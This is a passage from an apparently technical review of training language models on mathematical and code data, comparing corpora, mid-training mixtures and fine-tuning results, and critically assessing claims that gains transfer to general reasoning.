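Further training on mathematical text predates MathPile. Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022), in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, created Minerva by training Google's PaLM models further on 38.5 billion tokens of mathematical web pages and arXiv papers, plus a 5% share of general text. The web pages came from sites that display formulas with MathJax, which allowed the team to keep the formulas intact.

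Google did not release Minerva or its data. Azerbayev, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) built an open equivalent, Llemma, by training Code Llama further on Proof-Pile-2, a corpus of 55 billion tokens from arXiv papers, OpenWebMath and mathematical code. They added 5% general text and code to help preserve the model's existing abilities.

For DeepSeekMath, Shao and colleagues collected 120 billion tokens of mathematical web pages. They trained a fast classifier to find pages similar to those in OpenWebMath, then identified the websites where it found many such pages. People marked the mathematical sections of those sites, and the team added pages from them to the training set and retrained the classifier. They stopped after four rounds, when they were finding almost no new pages. Their final mixture was 56% web mathematics, 20% GitHub code, 10% arXiv papers, 10% ordinary text and 4% mathematical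 code.

| Model | Starting model | Further training | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minerva 8B | PaLM | 164 billion tokens | 4.1 → 16.2 | 1.5 → 14.1 |
| Minerva 62B | PaLM | 109 billion | 33.0 → 52.4 | 4.4 → 27.6 |
| Minerva 540B | PaLM | 26 billion | 56.5 → 58.8 | 8.8 → 33.6 |
| Llemma 7B | Code Llama | 200 billion | 10.5 → 36.4 | 4.5 → 18.0 |
| Llemma 34B | Code Llama | 50 billion | 29.6 → 51.5 | 12.2 → 25.0 |
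| DeepSeekMath 7B | DeepSeek-Coder | 500 billion | 29.0 → 64.2 | 12.5 → 36.2 |

These gains are far larger than any in the MathPile experiment, and further training on good mathematical text clearly improves models' performance at mathematics. DeepSeekMath matched a Minerva model with 77 times as many parameters. The largest Minerva gained only 2.3 points on GSM8K, perhaps because PaLM could already solve many easy word problems at that size and because this Minerva had the shortest further training.

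The Llemma results also provide a small test of code training, since they include scores for both Llama 2 and Code Llama, which is Llama 2 trained on another half a trillion tokens of code. At 7 billion parameters, the GSM8K score fell from 11.8% to 10.5% and the MATH score rose from 3.2% to 4.5%, so the code training hardly changed the model's ability to solve mathematics problems in words. Further training on 200 billion tokens of Proof-Pile-2 more than tripled both scores.

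Outside mathematics, DeepSeekMath scored 54.9% on MMLU, compared with 42.9% for the version of DeepSeek-Coder it started from and 49.1% for the finished DeepSeek-Coder. The starting version had not yet gone through its cooldown, so the fairer estimate of the gain is about 6 points, measured against the finished model. Against that same model, DeepSeekMath gained 4.3 points on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 difficult BIG-Bench tasks (55.2% to 59.5%), but scored 7.8 points lower on MBPP, a set of short Python problems. Shao and colleagues credit mathematical training with improving language understanding and reasoning, but the new mixture also contained ordinary text and code, so mathematics may not account for all of the gains.

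### Code before mathematics

Shao and colleagues isolated the effects better by training the 1.3-billion-parameter model on code, mathematics or general text in different orders. For these runs, they used an earlier, 89-billion-token version of their mathematical corpus.

| Further training | GSM8K | MATH | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.9 | 3.0 | 24.5 | 28.1 | 12.2 |
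| 400 billion general | 2.9 | 3.2 | 25.9 | 27.7 | 15.2 |
| 400 billion code | 5.9 | 3.6 | 25.0 | 31.5 | 25.0 |
| 150 billion mathematics | 20.5 | 13.1 | 32.3 | 32.5 | 11.6 |
| General, then mathematics | 19.1 | 14.4 | 33.1 | 32.7 | 12.8 |
| Code, then mathematics | 21.9 | 15.3 | 36.2 | 35.3 | 12.2 |
| Code and mathematics mixed | 17.6 | 12.1 | 33.5 | 35.6 | 29.3 |

A model trained on code and then mathematics scored 2.8 points higher on GSM8K and 0.9 points higher on MATH than one trained on the same amount of general text before the mathematics. Shao and colleagues conclude that code training improves reasoning, "at least for mathematical reasoning". A second run could change differences this small, but the code-trained model also scored about three points higher on both MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard. Since both models trained on equal amounts of text and the same mathematics, this is one of the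 cleaner pieces of evidence that code can help outside programming.

When the team instead mixed the code and mathematics together, the model solved fewer problems on GSM8K and MATH than the model trained on mathematics alone, even though it trained on the same amount of mathematics plus 400 billion tokens of code. A shortage of mathematics could explain why code lowered the scores in Zhao and colleagues' removal experiments, but it cannot explain the drop here. Shao and colleagues suspect that a model this small cannot absorb both at once. Mixing preserved programming ability, which fell by half when the model trained on code first and then mathematics. It also helped the model solve mathematics problems by writing Python programs, raising GSM8K accuracy by that method from 11.4% to 19.7%.

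The MMLU result may be the most relevant to the broad claim about reasoning. Training on mathematics raised the score by 7.8 points, while training on more than twice as much general text raised it by 1.4. Some of the gain from mathematics must come from technical subjects, which make up 18 of the 57 in MMLU. In a separate run with the full corpus, the score on those subjects rose by 13.6 points, which alone would raise the average across all subjects by about 4.3 points. So other subjects probably improved too, although the two runs used different versions of the corpus.

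Better reasoning is only one possible explanation. The original model scored 24.5%, no better than guessing among four options. Mathematical web pages contain many exam questions, which may have taught the model how to answer multiple-choice questions, a skill that would help in law as much as in algebra. Repeating the experiment with a model that already scored well above chance would help distinguish the two explanations.

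### The trouble with research papers

Shao and colleagues also tested a second arXiv collection, with 28 billion tokens, and again found no notable improvement on GSM8K or MATH. The 7-billion-parameter model fell from 29.0% to 28.1% on GSM8K, a smaller loss than with MathPile, and from 12.5% to 11.1% on MATH. Its score on a test of writing computer-checkable proofs fell from 21.7% to 11.9%, which is surprising because research papers contain many proofs.

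The team cautions that this result is tentative because they did not test arXiv papers in combination with other data, in larger models, or on tasks closer to research. They also kept the papers in their own final mixture. Azerbayev and colleagues compared mixtures by how well the trained model predicted solutions from MATH, and preferred twice as much web text as arXiv text. But perplexity ranged only from 1.478 for the best mixture to 1.489 for the worst. A model may learn notation and terminology from research papers that help only when it also learns problem-solving from other data.

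### FineMath, MegaMath and Nemotron-CC-Math

The newer corpora rely mainly on web pages. Hugging Face's FineMath selects clear, step-by-step explanations using a classifier that scores pages from 1 to 5. The version with pages scoring 3 or higher has 34 billion tokens, and the stricter FineMath-4+ has 9.6 billion.

*MegaMath* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is much larger, with 371.6 billion tokens. It contains 279 billion tokens of web text, 28.1 billion of mathematical code and 64.5 billion of synthetic text and code. Common extraction tools drop formulas, so the team converted the formulas to LaTeX before extracting the text. In short training runs with a 1-billion-parameter model, this raised the average score on five mathematics tests from 22.0% to 23.8%. The team also selected the best pages and had a language model tidy them to produce MegaMath-Web-Pro, a 15.1-billion-token subset.

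Zhou and colleagues tested how much code to combine with mathematical text, using runs of 5 billion tokens:

| Share of code | Solving in words | Solving by writing Python |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 19.0 | 15.6 |
| 12.5% | 19.3 | 17.4 |
| 20% | 19.5 | 18.4 |
| 33.3% | 16.4 | 17.5 |
| 50% | 17.5 | 18.8 |

They recommend at most 20% code. The table supports a limit near that for problems solved in words, but the apparent benefit below it is only half a point. Scores at 50% are higher than at 33.3% in both columns, which suggests that random variation between runs is at least that large. The total was fixed, so adding code also left less room for mathematical text.

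Format had a much larger effect. After 5 billion tokens of training on FineMath-4+, the model averaged 28.3% on the five main mathematics tests, compared with 48.8% after training on question-and-answer pairs that a language model had extracted and rewritten from web pages. On a wider set of tests, some only indirectly related to mathematics, the same change raised the average from 19.6% to 23.6%. Much of the gain on the main tests may therefore come from training on text that resembles them.

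In *Nemotron-CC-Math*, Karimi Mahabadi, Satheesh and colleagues (2025) at NVIDIA used the page addresses in earlier corpora, including FineMath and MegaMath, to retrieve the original pages. They opened each page in Lynx, a text-only browser that keeps the layout of equations and code, then had a 14-billion-parameter language model remove clutter and rewrite all formulas in LaTeX. The resulting corpus has 133 billion tokens, of which the best 52 billion form Nemotron-CC-Math-4+.

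The corpora were compared by continuing to train a partly trained 8-billion-parameter model for 100 billion tokens. In each run, 30% of the data came from one mathematical corpus, and the other 70% was the same in every run.

| Mathematical corpus | Size | GSM8K | MATH | MMLU | MMLU, technical subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenWebMath | 14.7 billion | 71.4 | 29.2 | 65.6 | 58.8 |
| MegaMath-Web-Pro | 15.1 billion | 73.5 | 34.0 | 66.8 | 60.9 |
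| FineMath-4+ | 9.6 billion | 76.0 | 35.8 | 66.7 | 61.6 |
| Nemotron-CC-Math-4+ | 52.3 billion | 76.3 | 40.6 | 67.6 | 62.7 |

This experiment is closer to real practice than training on mathematics alone, and it shows that the quality of the mathematics slightly affects general scores. However, every run contained 30% mathematics, so the experiment cannot show whether 30% is better than none. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues conclude that high-quality mathematical data improves general knowledge, but their results support only the claim that their corpus leads to higher general scores than other mathematical corpora do.

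Dataset size may explain part of the lead. Each run used 30 billion tokens of mathematics, so training on FineMath-4+ took about three passes through the data, while Nemotron-CC-Math-4+ required no repetition. But size cannot explain all of it, because in longer runs of 300 billion tokens, the full web portion of MegaMath was large enough to avoid repetition yet gave the lowest MATH score, 31.6%, against 44.2% for the larger version of Nemotron-CC-Math. That version's MMLU advantage over FineMath in those runs was only 0.3 points.

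The paper's abstract also reports a gain of up to 14.3 points on MBPP+, a version of MBPP with stricter tests. That figure comes from a comparison with FineMath, whose model scored 57.6% on MBPP but only 29.2% on MBPP+. The other models scored 12 to 15 points lower on MBPP+ than on MBPP, so something unusual probably happened in the FineMath run, such as a formatting error. On ordinary MBPP, the FineMath model was slightly ahead. The gains on HumanEval, between 2.0 and 4.0 points in the longer runs, are more believable. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues attribute the programming gains to the code that their method preserves on mathematical pages. About 4.3 million of the 101 million documents contain code. If they are right, the gains come from training on explained code rather than from transfer from mathematics.

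### Rankings that change with the experiment

In four comparisons of mathematical corpora, each team's own corpus came out ahead. Zhou and colleagues found that MegaMath-Web-Pro beat FineMath-4+ by at least 4 points on mathematics, but Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues found FineMath-4+ ahead of MegaMath-Web-Pro on both GSM8K and MATH. Wang and colleagues found that a sample of OpenWebMath did worse than MathPile's textbooks, but Shao and colleagues found that the full OpenWebMath did far better than the full MathPile.

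The experiments differ in model size, length of training and the share of other text, so their results can differ without any being wrong. Small differences may also be due to chance. When Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues had four language models clean the same 7 million pages, GSM8K scores after training ranged from 73.9% to 80.0%, and larger cleaning models did not consistently lead to higher scores. A lead of a point or two on one test is therefore a weak reason to choose one corpus over another.

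Developers have since adopted several of these corpora for general pretraining. *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025) includes Nemotron-CC-Math in the model's data, and *daVinci-LLM* (2026) combines parts of that corpus with parts of MegaMath. According to the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), the developers rebuilt a rewritten version of MegaMath because the original had been rewritten with Meta's Llama 3.1, whose license terms might have restricted what they could release. They used an open OpenAI model instead and included web pages collected through 2025.

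*Limite 1B* (2026) instead describes a model pretrained on 236 billion tokens chosen to contain as little besides mathematics as possible. Question-and-answer material makes up 46% of the mixture, and synthetic textbooks, lecture notes and classroom conversations make up another 19%. The developers still wanted the language to be varied enough for the model to understand problems written in different styles.

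## Mid-training on mathematics and code, and what it does to later training

Many developers now save much of their best mathematics and code for mid-training, as Ettinger and colleagues did for Olmo 3, because a few billion tokens have more influence in a short stage. The falling learning rate may also help. *OctoThinker* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) argues that lowering the rate amplifies the effect of newly added data, and that mid-training takes less compute because it is short. A developer can also mid-train several versions of one pretrained model and compare them.

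Mid-training adds technical data to a model that already handles language and knows many facts, so a lower score afterwards means that the model has lost an ability. When the whole pretraining mixture changes, a lower score can mean that the model never acquired the ability. Most teams compare the mid-trained model only with the model they started from, not with a copy trained equally long on ordinary text, so they can't separate the effect of the technical data from that of the extra training and the new learning-rate schedule. The stage itself can have a large effect. A cooldown removed most of the differences between the recipes of Aryabumi and colleagues.

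### Seven models and 27 billion tokens

In *PRISM*, Runwal, Agrawal and colleagues at IBM (2026) mid-trained seven open models with 3 to 24 billion parameters on about 27 billion tokens each. For IBM's 8-billion-parameter Granite-3.3, they compared three mixtures with the same token budget. All three included general web pages and chat conversations. The first added mathematics, the second added mathematics and code, and the third added mathematics, code and science.

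| Test | Base model | Math | Math and code | Math, code and science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics average | 8.95 | 36.43 | 44.99 | 48.75 |
| Programming average | 2.07 | 2.81 | 10.71 | 10.58 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 22.56 | 17.34 | 19.02 | 29.12 |
| MMLU | 62.56 | 64.29 | 62.65 | 62.98 |
| MMLU-Pro | 23.82 | 29.86 | 28.40 | 29.55 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 24.68 | 25.57 | 26.87 | 26.32 |
| HellaSwag | 83.46 | 78.72 | 78.09 | 78.12 |
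| WinoGrande | 80.35 | 75.30 | 74.74 | 74.90 |
| TruthfulQA | 52.24 | 46.04 | 47.36 | 46.96 |

The mathematics average covers AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and 500 problems from MATH. The programming average covers LiveCodeBench and Codeforces. TruthfulQA tests whether a model avoids repeating popular misconceptions.

Mathematical data greatly improved mathematics scores but had almost no effect on programming scores, which improved only when the mixture included code. The best evidence of transfer is the six-point gain on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question. But many MMLU-Pro questions require calculation, and scores on ordinary MMLU rose by only 1.7 points. A general improvement in reasoning should also have raised scores on BIG-Bench Hard and on MuSR, which asks questions about long stories such as murder mysteries, but those scores rose by only 0.9 and 0.2 points.

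The losses are as large as the gain on MMLU-Pro. With mathematics alone, HellaSwag fell by 4.7 points, WinoGrande by 5.1 and TruthfulQA by 6.2. Adding code and science changed these scores little. HellaSwag has about 10,000 questions, so its drop is too large to be explained by the choice of questions. Runwal and colleagues attribute the losses to interference from the specialized data. Resuming training at a higher learning rate can also harm a finished model, and a run on 27 billion tokens of web text would show how much of the loss comes from resuming training this way.

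The five-point drop on GPQA-Diamond is less certain, because it amounts to only about ten of the 198 questions. Both scores are below chance, which suggests that the models often failed to answer in a form the grader could read. *PRISM* also lists the 3-billion-parameter Granite-4 Micro in two tables after what seems to be the same mid-training. The two entries have identical averages on general tests, so they probably describe one model, but their GPQA-Diamond scores are 25.93% and 34.34%, a larger difference than the five-point drop.

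Adding code raised the mathematics average by 8.6 points, even though it left less room for mathematics data. In the removal experiments of Zhao and colleagues, by contrast, pure code lowered mathematics scores. The results may differ because the code data here included programming problems with long written-out reasoning. The science data consisted entirely of such worked solutions, and adding it raised the mathematics average by another 3.8 points. The models may have benefited from more examples of extended reasoning, whatever the subject.

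### What the averages hide

The abstract of *PRISM* describes general performance as preserved. For Granite-3.3, this is based on the average of six tests from a public leaderboard, which rose from 66.15 to 66.47 after mid-training on mathematics alone. One of the six is GSM8K, a test of school arithmetic, and its 15.6-point gain hid losses in common sense. The average of the other five tests fell from 68.1 to 65.4.

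The other models vary more. The second average in the table below comes from a later, harder leaderboard, which includes MATH and MMLU-Pro. All seven models were trained on the mixture of mathematics, code and science.

| Model | First general average | Second general average | Mathematics average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-3.3 8B | 66.15 → 66.48 | 20.10 → 23.03 | 8.95 → 48.75 |
| Granite-4 Micro 3B | 66.01 → 62.91 | 21.82 → 20.53 | 26.28 → 42.96 |
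| Granite-4-H Micro 3B | 64.49 → 64.21 | 18.99 → 18.75 | 13.32 → 46.64 |
| Nemotron-H 8B | 71.35 → 68.84 | 23.84 → 26.08 | 17.96 → 39.53 |
| Mistral 7B | 60.88 → 59.99 | 14.89 → 19.68 | 0.59 → 41.28 |
| LLaMA-3.1 8B | 62.76 → 65.21 | 14.09 → 21.46 | 2.24 → 36.41 |
| Mistral-Small 24B | 74.98 → 69.52 | 27.29 → 27.42 | 9.48 → 47.02 |

The first average fell in five of the seven models. It rose by 2.45 points for LLaMA-3.1, but a GSM8K gain as large as Granite's would by itself raise the average by more than that. It fell by 5.46 points, or about 33 points in total across the six tests, for Mistral-Small, which was the largest model and the best at the start. The small pretraining experiments left open whether larger models would lose less. These results don't suggest that they would, but the models differ in too many ways to show that larger models lose more. A strong model may already have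 trained on better general text than the web pages in this mixture.

### The loss of long-context retrieval

After mid-training on mathematics and code, Granite-3.3 became much worse at finding information in very long inputs. Its score on RULER, which tests this ability, fell from 59.09 to 6.46 on inputs of 128,000 tokens. The subject of the data probably had nothing to do with the loss. Runwal and colleagues attribute it to the length of the training passages, which were cut at 8,192 tokens. A model that never has to connect distant parts of a text during mid-training can lose the ability to do so.

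Two further results support this. On inputs of about 8,000 tokens, the score rose from 85.81 to 89.02, so the model got worse only at lengths absent from the mid-training data. The team then trained it for 1,000 more steps on long passages, which raised the score at 128,000 tokens to 38.41. Averaging the parameters of the mid-trained model (weighted 85%) and the base model (15%) before this training raised the score to 42.16. About 95% of the pool of long passages was mathematics and code, so technical data did not prevent the recovery.

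Passage length may also explain some of the other losses. Granite-4 Micro's first general average fell by 3.1 points after mid-training on passages of 8,192 tokens, but by only 1.5 points with passages of 32,768 tokens.

### Reinforcement learning after mid-training

In the reinforcement learning stage of *PRISM*, the model writes 16 answers to each problem and a program checks them. Each answer then gets a weight, called its advantage, which depends on how its reward r compares with the rewards of the other answers:

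advantage = (r − average r) / (standard deviation of r + a small constant)

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If all 16 answers are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the rewards on that problem.

The table compares two mid-training mixtures followed by the same reinforcement learning on mathematics and code. Each cell gives the score before and after reinforcement learning.

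| Model | Mid-training mixture | Mathematics | Programming | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 8B | Math and code | 38.0 → 42.6 | 6.5 → 12.1 | 19.5 → 23.1 |
| LLaMA-3.1 8B | Math, code and science | 36.4 → 39.8 | 5.8 → 12.5 | 21.0 → 34.0 |
| Granite-3.3 8B | Math and code | 45.0 → 53.2 | 10.7 → 19.8 | 19.0 → 35.5 |
| Granite-3.3 8B | Math, code and science | 48.8 → 52.0 | 10.6 → 20.4 | 29.1 → 52.9 |
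| Mistral 7B | Math and code | 29.3 → 48.6 | 10.2 → 16.7 | 16.0 → 29.1 |
| Mistral 7B | Math, code and science | 41.3 → 48.3 | 9.8 → 16.0 | 24.1 → 40.9 |

Including science data in mid-training raised final GPQA-Diamond scores by 11 to 17 points. (One summary in the paper gives a gain of 17 to 28 points over mid-training without science, but the table does not support that range.) Adding science only during reinforcement learning had little effect. Granite-3.3, mid-trained without science, scored 35.5% when reinforcement learning also omitted it and 35.7% when reinforcement learning included it. Runwal and colleagues report the best checkpoint of each run, which makes every score somewhat too high, but all three models scored higher with science in mid-training.

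This is good evidence that the results of reinforcement learning depend on the data used earlier in training. It also counts against broad transfer, because if mathematics and code taught reasoning that works in any field, these models should have needed less science data to do well on science questions.

The mathematics scores changed differently. Before reinforcement learning, Mistral 7B scored 12 points higher in mathematics if its mid-training had included science, but afterwards the versions with and without science were level. Granite's smaller advantage also disappeared. Reinforcement learning could apparently produce the same gain in mathematics that these models had got from mid-training on science.

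Runwal and colleagues also applied reinforcement learning directly to four base models, without mid-training. AIME scores stayed near zero in three of them, while Nemotron-H made moderate progress. Granite-3.3's final scores were about 37 points lower in mathematics, 14 in programming and 5 in science than with mid-training. The team concludes that mid-training is essential.

The choice of problems favored the mid-trained models, however. The mathematics problems were those the mid-trained Granite had solved exactly once in 16 attempts. A model with a 1-in-16 chance of solving a problem has about a 64% chance of solving it at least once in 16 new attempts, so it can often learn from the problem. For a base model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts, that chance is 1.6%. The team acknowledges that choosing problems to suit each model would probably give better results. Starting with easier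 problems would test more fairly how far a base model can get without mid-training.

The science result for Granite-3.3 also fits poorly with the team's conclusion. A final score 5 points below the full pipeline's 51.5% would be about 46%, but Granite mid-trained on mathematics and code alone reached only 35.7% after reinforcement learning that included science. For science questions, that mid-training may have been worse than no mid-training. The other dense base models, LLaMA and Mistral, did not show this pattern, and their GPQA-Diamond scores fell below their starting values.

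The team also measured how far each stage moved the parameters. In Granite-3.3, mid-training changed more than 90% of them by at least 1%, while reinforcement learning changed about 5%. Reinforcement learning made changes of similar size in similar parts of the network from either starting point. The abstract describes these changes as identical, but the measurements don't show that the parameters moved in the same direction.

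### Subject matter or worked solutions

The mathematical data in *PRISM* combined web pages with a large collection of problems and worked solutions. Stronger models had written many of these solutions, as well as many of those for the code and science problems, often with long chains of reasoning. A model trained on this material learns both mathematics and to write at length before answering, and the study cannot separate the effects of the two.

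Mid-training made answers much longer. On 200 problems from MATH, Granite-3.3's median answer grew from 120 tokens to 2,254. In the main evaluation, mid-training raised Nemotron-H's score on MATH problems from 49.5% to 76.6%. But in the 200-problem test, which added a request to reason step by step and limited answers to 7,680 tokens, the base model scored 66.6% and mid-training lowered the score to 61.6%. Reinforcement learning then raised it to 83.0%. Much of the gain in the main evaluation may therefore have come from getting the model to write out its reasoning, which a sentence in the prompt could partly achieve.

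In a separate run on Granite-4 Micro, the first 10.5 billion tokens of mathematics and code raised the mathematics average by 13.9 points, and the next 21 billion added only 2.2. This rapid early improvement also suggests that the model was learning a new way of answering, though a model learning mathematics from very good material could improve as quickly.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues came closer to separating the ingredients. They wanted to know why reinforcement learning worked well on Qwen2.5, a model family from Alibaba, and badly on Meta's Llama 3.2. The 3-billion-parameter Llama tended to give an answer immediately and then repeat itself until it reached the length limit. The team mid-trained it on 20 billion tokens of various mixtures, each followed by the same kind of reinforcement learning:

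- Mathematical web pages from MegaMath-Web-Pro gave significant gains after reinforcement learning. FineMath-4+ gave only marginal ones, and the model went on repeating itself.
- Replacing a tenth of the web pages with short worked solutions brought no further gain after reinforcement learning.
- Long worked solutions in the same proportion helped much more, but they also made training unstable, with sudden drops in accuracy.
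- Making 1% of the mixture ordinary instructions and replies allowed the short solutions to help. It did not fully stabilize training after the long ones.

The first result shows that mathematical text can prepare a model for reinforcement learning without a collection of solved problems. However, a language model had rewritten the MegaMath pages, which may have made them more like worked solutions, so the result does not isolate the effect of subject matter. Two of the researchers had helped to create MegaMath. Their ranking may not hold for other models, since Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues found the reverse. The team lists separating the format of the problems from their content as future work.

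For the final models, the team trained on 200 billion tokens at a constant learning rate, then on 20 billion more at a falling rate. Mathematical web pages made up 72.5% of the data mixture in the first stage. After reinforcement learning, the 3-billion-parameter version trained on long solutions performed as well in mathematics as Qwen2.5 of the same size. The reported tests cover only mathematics and the technical subjects of MMLU, so they don't measure any loss in other abilities.

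Scores before reinforcement learning did not reliably predict scores afterwards. In a longer run, checkpoints at 70 billion and 100 billion tokens scored about the same before reinforcement learning, but the later one did better after it. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* reports a clearer case with logic puzzles. One version of a small model solved 2.09% of them before reinforcement learning and 12.24% after. Another started at 1.86% and reached 24.54%. A developer who chooses a mid-training mixture by testing the model before reinforcement learning may pick the wrong one.

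### Solved problems from the start

A developer could include worked solutions throughout pretraining instead of saving them for later. Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025) tested this at NVIDIA in *Front-Loading Reasoning*, pretraining four 8-billion-parameter models from scratch on 1 trillion tokens each. The baseline used a general corpus that already contained mathematics and code. In the other three, solved problems replaced 20% of that corpus. Because the baseline also trained on technical text, the experiment is better evidence about the effect of solved problems than about the effect of mathematics and code as subjects.

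The most varied set of problems was 56% mathematics, 17% code and 27% science and general reasoning. It raised the mathematics average from 47.2% to 75.6% and the average of MMLU and MMLU-Pro from 47.1% to 54.4%. An average of common-sense, science and reading tests, including HellaSwag and WinoGrande, rose only from 75.6% to 76.5%. Runwal and colleagues found that scores on HellaSwag and WinoGrande fell after mid-training. Spreading the problems throughout pretraining may avoid such losses, but the two studies also used different mixtures and models.

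A smaller set of better solutions helped less, with a mathematics average of 52.6%. Akter and colleagues conclude that variety and scale matter more than quality at this stage. But the set had only 1.2 million examples. They would have to average about 167,000 tokens each to fill 200 billion tokens without repetition, so the model must have trained on the same solutions many times, which could explain much of the weak result.

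The researchers then fine-tuned all four models on the high-quality solutions. The models that had trained on solved problems from the start stayed ahead, even when the baseline received twice as much fine-tuning. But doubling the fine-tuning data adds far less than the 200 billion tokens of solved problems that the other models had already seen, so this result does not prove the paper's claim that a model cannot catch up later. The baseline with extra fine-tuning also came close to the weakest of those models in mathematics (48.1% against 50.5%) and scored slightly higher in science (40.7% against 40.0%). It was well behind in programming and slightly behind in following instructions.

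After reinforcement learning, the best model averaged 56.7% and the baseline 37.9%. On AIME 2024, they scored 45.2% and 12.3%. Part of the overall gap arose because the baseline's average on MMLU and MMLU-Pro fell from 47.1% after pretraining to 38.9% at the end. Fine-tuning on long solutions may have damaged its knowledge or its ability to answer multiple-choice questions, and either would exaggerate the benefit of early reasoning data.

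### Keeping general text in the mixture

None of these studies compares mid-training on technical data with equally long training on ordinary text. Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2026) make this comparison in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, but only for models with 70 million to 1 billion parameters. They trained each model on 128 billion tokens of web text, replacing part of the text with specialized data partway through. They then fine-tuned the models on four tasks, five times per task.

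They measured the loss on new examples of each task and on web text, to see how much the model had forgotten. The table gives changes in loss for 1-billion-parameter models, compared with the one trained only on web text. Negative numbers are improvements.

| Fine-tuning task | Task loss, 20% code | Task loss, 12% math | Web loss, 20% code | Web loss, 12% math |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | −0.286 | 0.000 | −0.005 | −0.018 |
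| GSM8K | −0.015 | −0.091 | +0.024 | −0.116 |
| General instructions | −0.001 | −0.006 | +0.030 | −0.008 |
| Science questions | +0.015 | +0.018 | +0.044 | −0.019 |

A change of −0.286 means that the probability the model gives the correct next token is about 33% higher on geometric average. The effect of code on GSM8K is only about 1.5%, and neither code nor mathematics helped with science questions. Liu and colleagues conclude that mid-training helps only in domains that match its data. This is the best-controlled mid-training evidence here, and it shows almost no transfer, although loss can miss improvements in problem-solving and models this small reason poorly.

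The team also reports that mid-training reduces forgetting. The mathematics mixture did so in all four tasks, but the code mixture did so only when the later task was also code, and it increased forgetting in the other three.

Switching entirely to specialized data worked less well than mixing. After fine-tuning on Python, a 160-million-parameter model with 20% code in its training mix had a task loss of 2.134 and a web loss of 5.079. A model that switched to 100% code had losses of 2.219 and 5.369, although it trained on about twice as many code tokens. It switched at 83 billion tokens, whereas the other model began mixing in code at 12.6 billion, so the two differed in both the share of code and the timing.

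A further experiment with code varied the starting point and the share separately. An 80% share gave the best results when it began early, but when it began late it did much worse than a 10% share. This seems to conflict with the success of concentrated technical data late in other models' training. One difference is that Runwal and colleagues restarted the learning rate for mid-training, whereas in this experiment it continued to fall along its original schedule. A model near the end of that schedule may be unable to adjust to a very different mixture.

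Code, like ordinary text, can be a useful addition. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) compared four mixtures for mid-training *Steerling-8B*: one heavy in mathematics, a balanced one, the balanced one with added code, and code alone. Only the balanced mixture with added code improved every benchmark. Part of that improvement was recovery from an unusual training method that had weakened the model's reasoning and knowledge late in pretraining.

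*Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* gives the clearest demonstration that general text prevents forgetting. The team used worked solutions to teach a 124-million-parameter model to solve logic puzzles. Some versions trained on the solutions alone after pretraining, while others trained on the same solutions alongside the usual text during the last part of pretraining.

| Training on puzzles | Puzzle tokens | Loss on general text | Average of five general tests |
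|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2.54 | 42.4% |
| Mixed with general text | 2.14 billion | 2.54 | 42.0% |
| Separate stage, lower learning rate | 2.04 billion | 7.05 | 36.4% |
| Separate stage, higher learning rate | 2.04 billion | 15.10 | 35.6% |

The last version predicted ordinary text worse than a model that gave equal probability to each of 50,000 possible tokens, which would have a loss of 10.8. Mixing in general text prevented nearly all the damage, even when puzzles made up a third of the tokens. Puzzles are much narrower than a mathematical corpus, and larger models may forget less. General text does not protect completely, since Granite-3.3 lost about five points on HellaSwag with web pages in its mixture.

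The same team tried keeping some pretraining text during reinforcement learning. This lowered the loss on general text in all eight comparisons, but changed the average score on the general tests by less than 0.7 points. Accuracy on the puzzles fell in most cases.

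## Fine-tuning studies of transfer from mathematics to other tasks

Fine-tuning takes far less compute than pretraining, so researchers can train several copies of one model on mathematics alone, varying only the training method or the data. But the model has usually learned from a great deal of mathematics and code already, so these experiments measure how a little more mathematics affects its other abilities, not what the mathematics in its pretraining data contributed.

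### An index of transfer

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 open models that developers had fine-tuned for reasoning. They sorted the tests into mathematics, other reasoning (programming, science, planning and health-care exams) and tasks that need little reasoning, such as following instructions or answering questions about a passage. For each group they calculated the average relative gain over the model before fine-tuning, then divided it by the gain in mathematics:

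gain(group) = average over the tests of (new score − old score) / old score

transferability index(group) = 100 × gain(group) / gain(mathematics)

An index of 50 means the other tests improved half as much as mathematics in relative terms. A negative index means they got worse while mathematics improved.

The paper lists indices for 15 models, nine trained by supervised fine-tuning and six by reinforcement learning. On tasks that need little reasoning, all nine supervised models had a negative index, and five of the six reinforcement learning models had a positive one. On reasoning tasks outside mathematics, only one of the 15 models had a negative index. The abstract's statement that most models fail to transfer their gains therefore fits the tasks that need little reasoning much better than the reasoning tasks.

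The survey's comparison favors reinforcement learning in one respect, because all six models trained that way started from base models, while seven of the nine supervised models started from versions already trained to follow instructions. An instruction-tuned model has more ability to follow instructions to lose, and a base model can gain a lot just by learning to answer in the expected form. The difference between the methods nearly disappears among the models with 32 billion parameters, where the one trained by reinforcement learning has indices of 15.8 and −6.8 and the best supervised one has 16.8 and −6.7.

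### The same problems, two training methods

Huan and colleagues removed this difference in a controlled experiment. They trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, a 14-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, on 47,000 mathematics problems. For supervised fine-tuning, a larger model wrote the solutions, and the team kept only those with the correct final answer. For reinforcement learning, the reward depended only on the final answer.

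| Test | Base model | Supervised | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| MATH (500 problems) | 60.4 | 85.0 | 87.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| HeadQA (health-care exams) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
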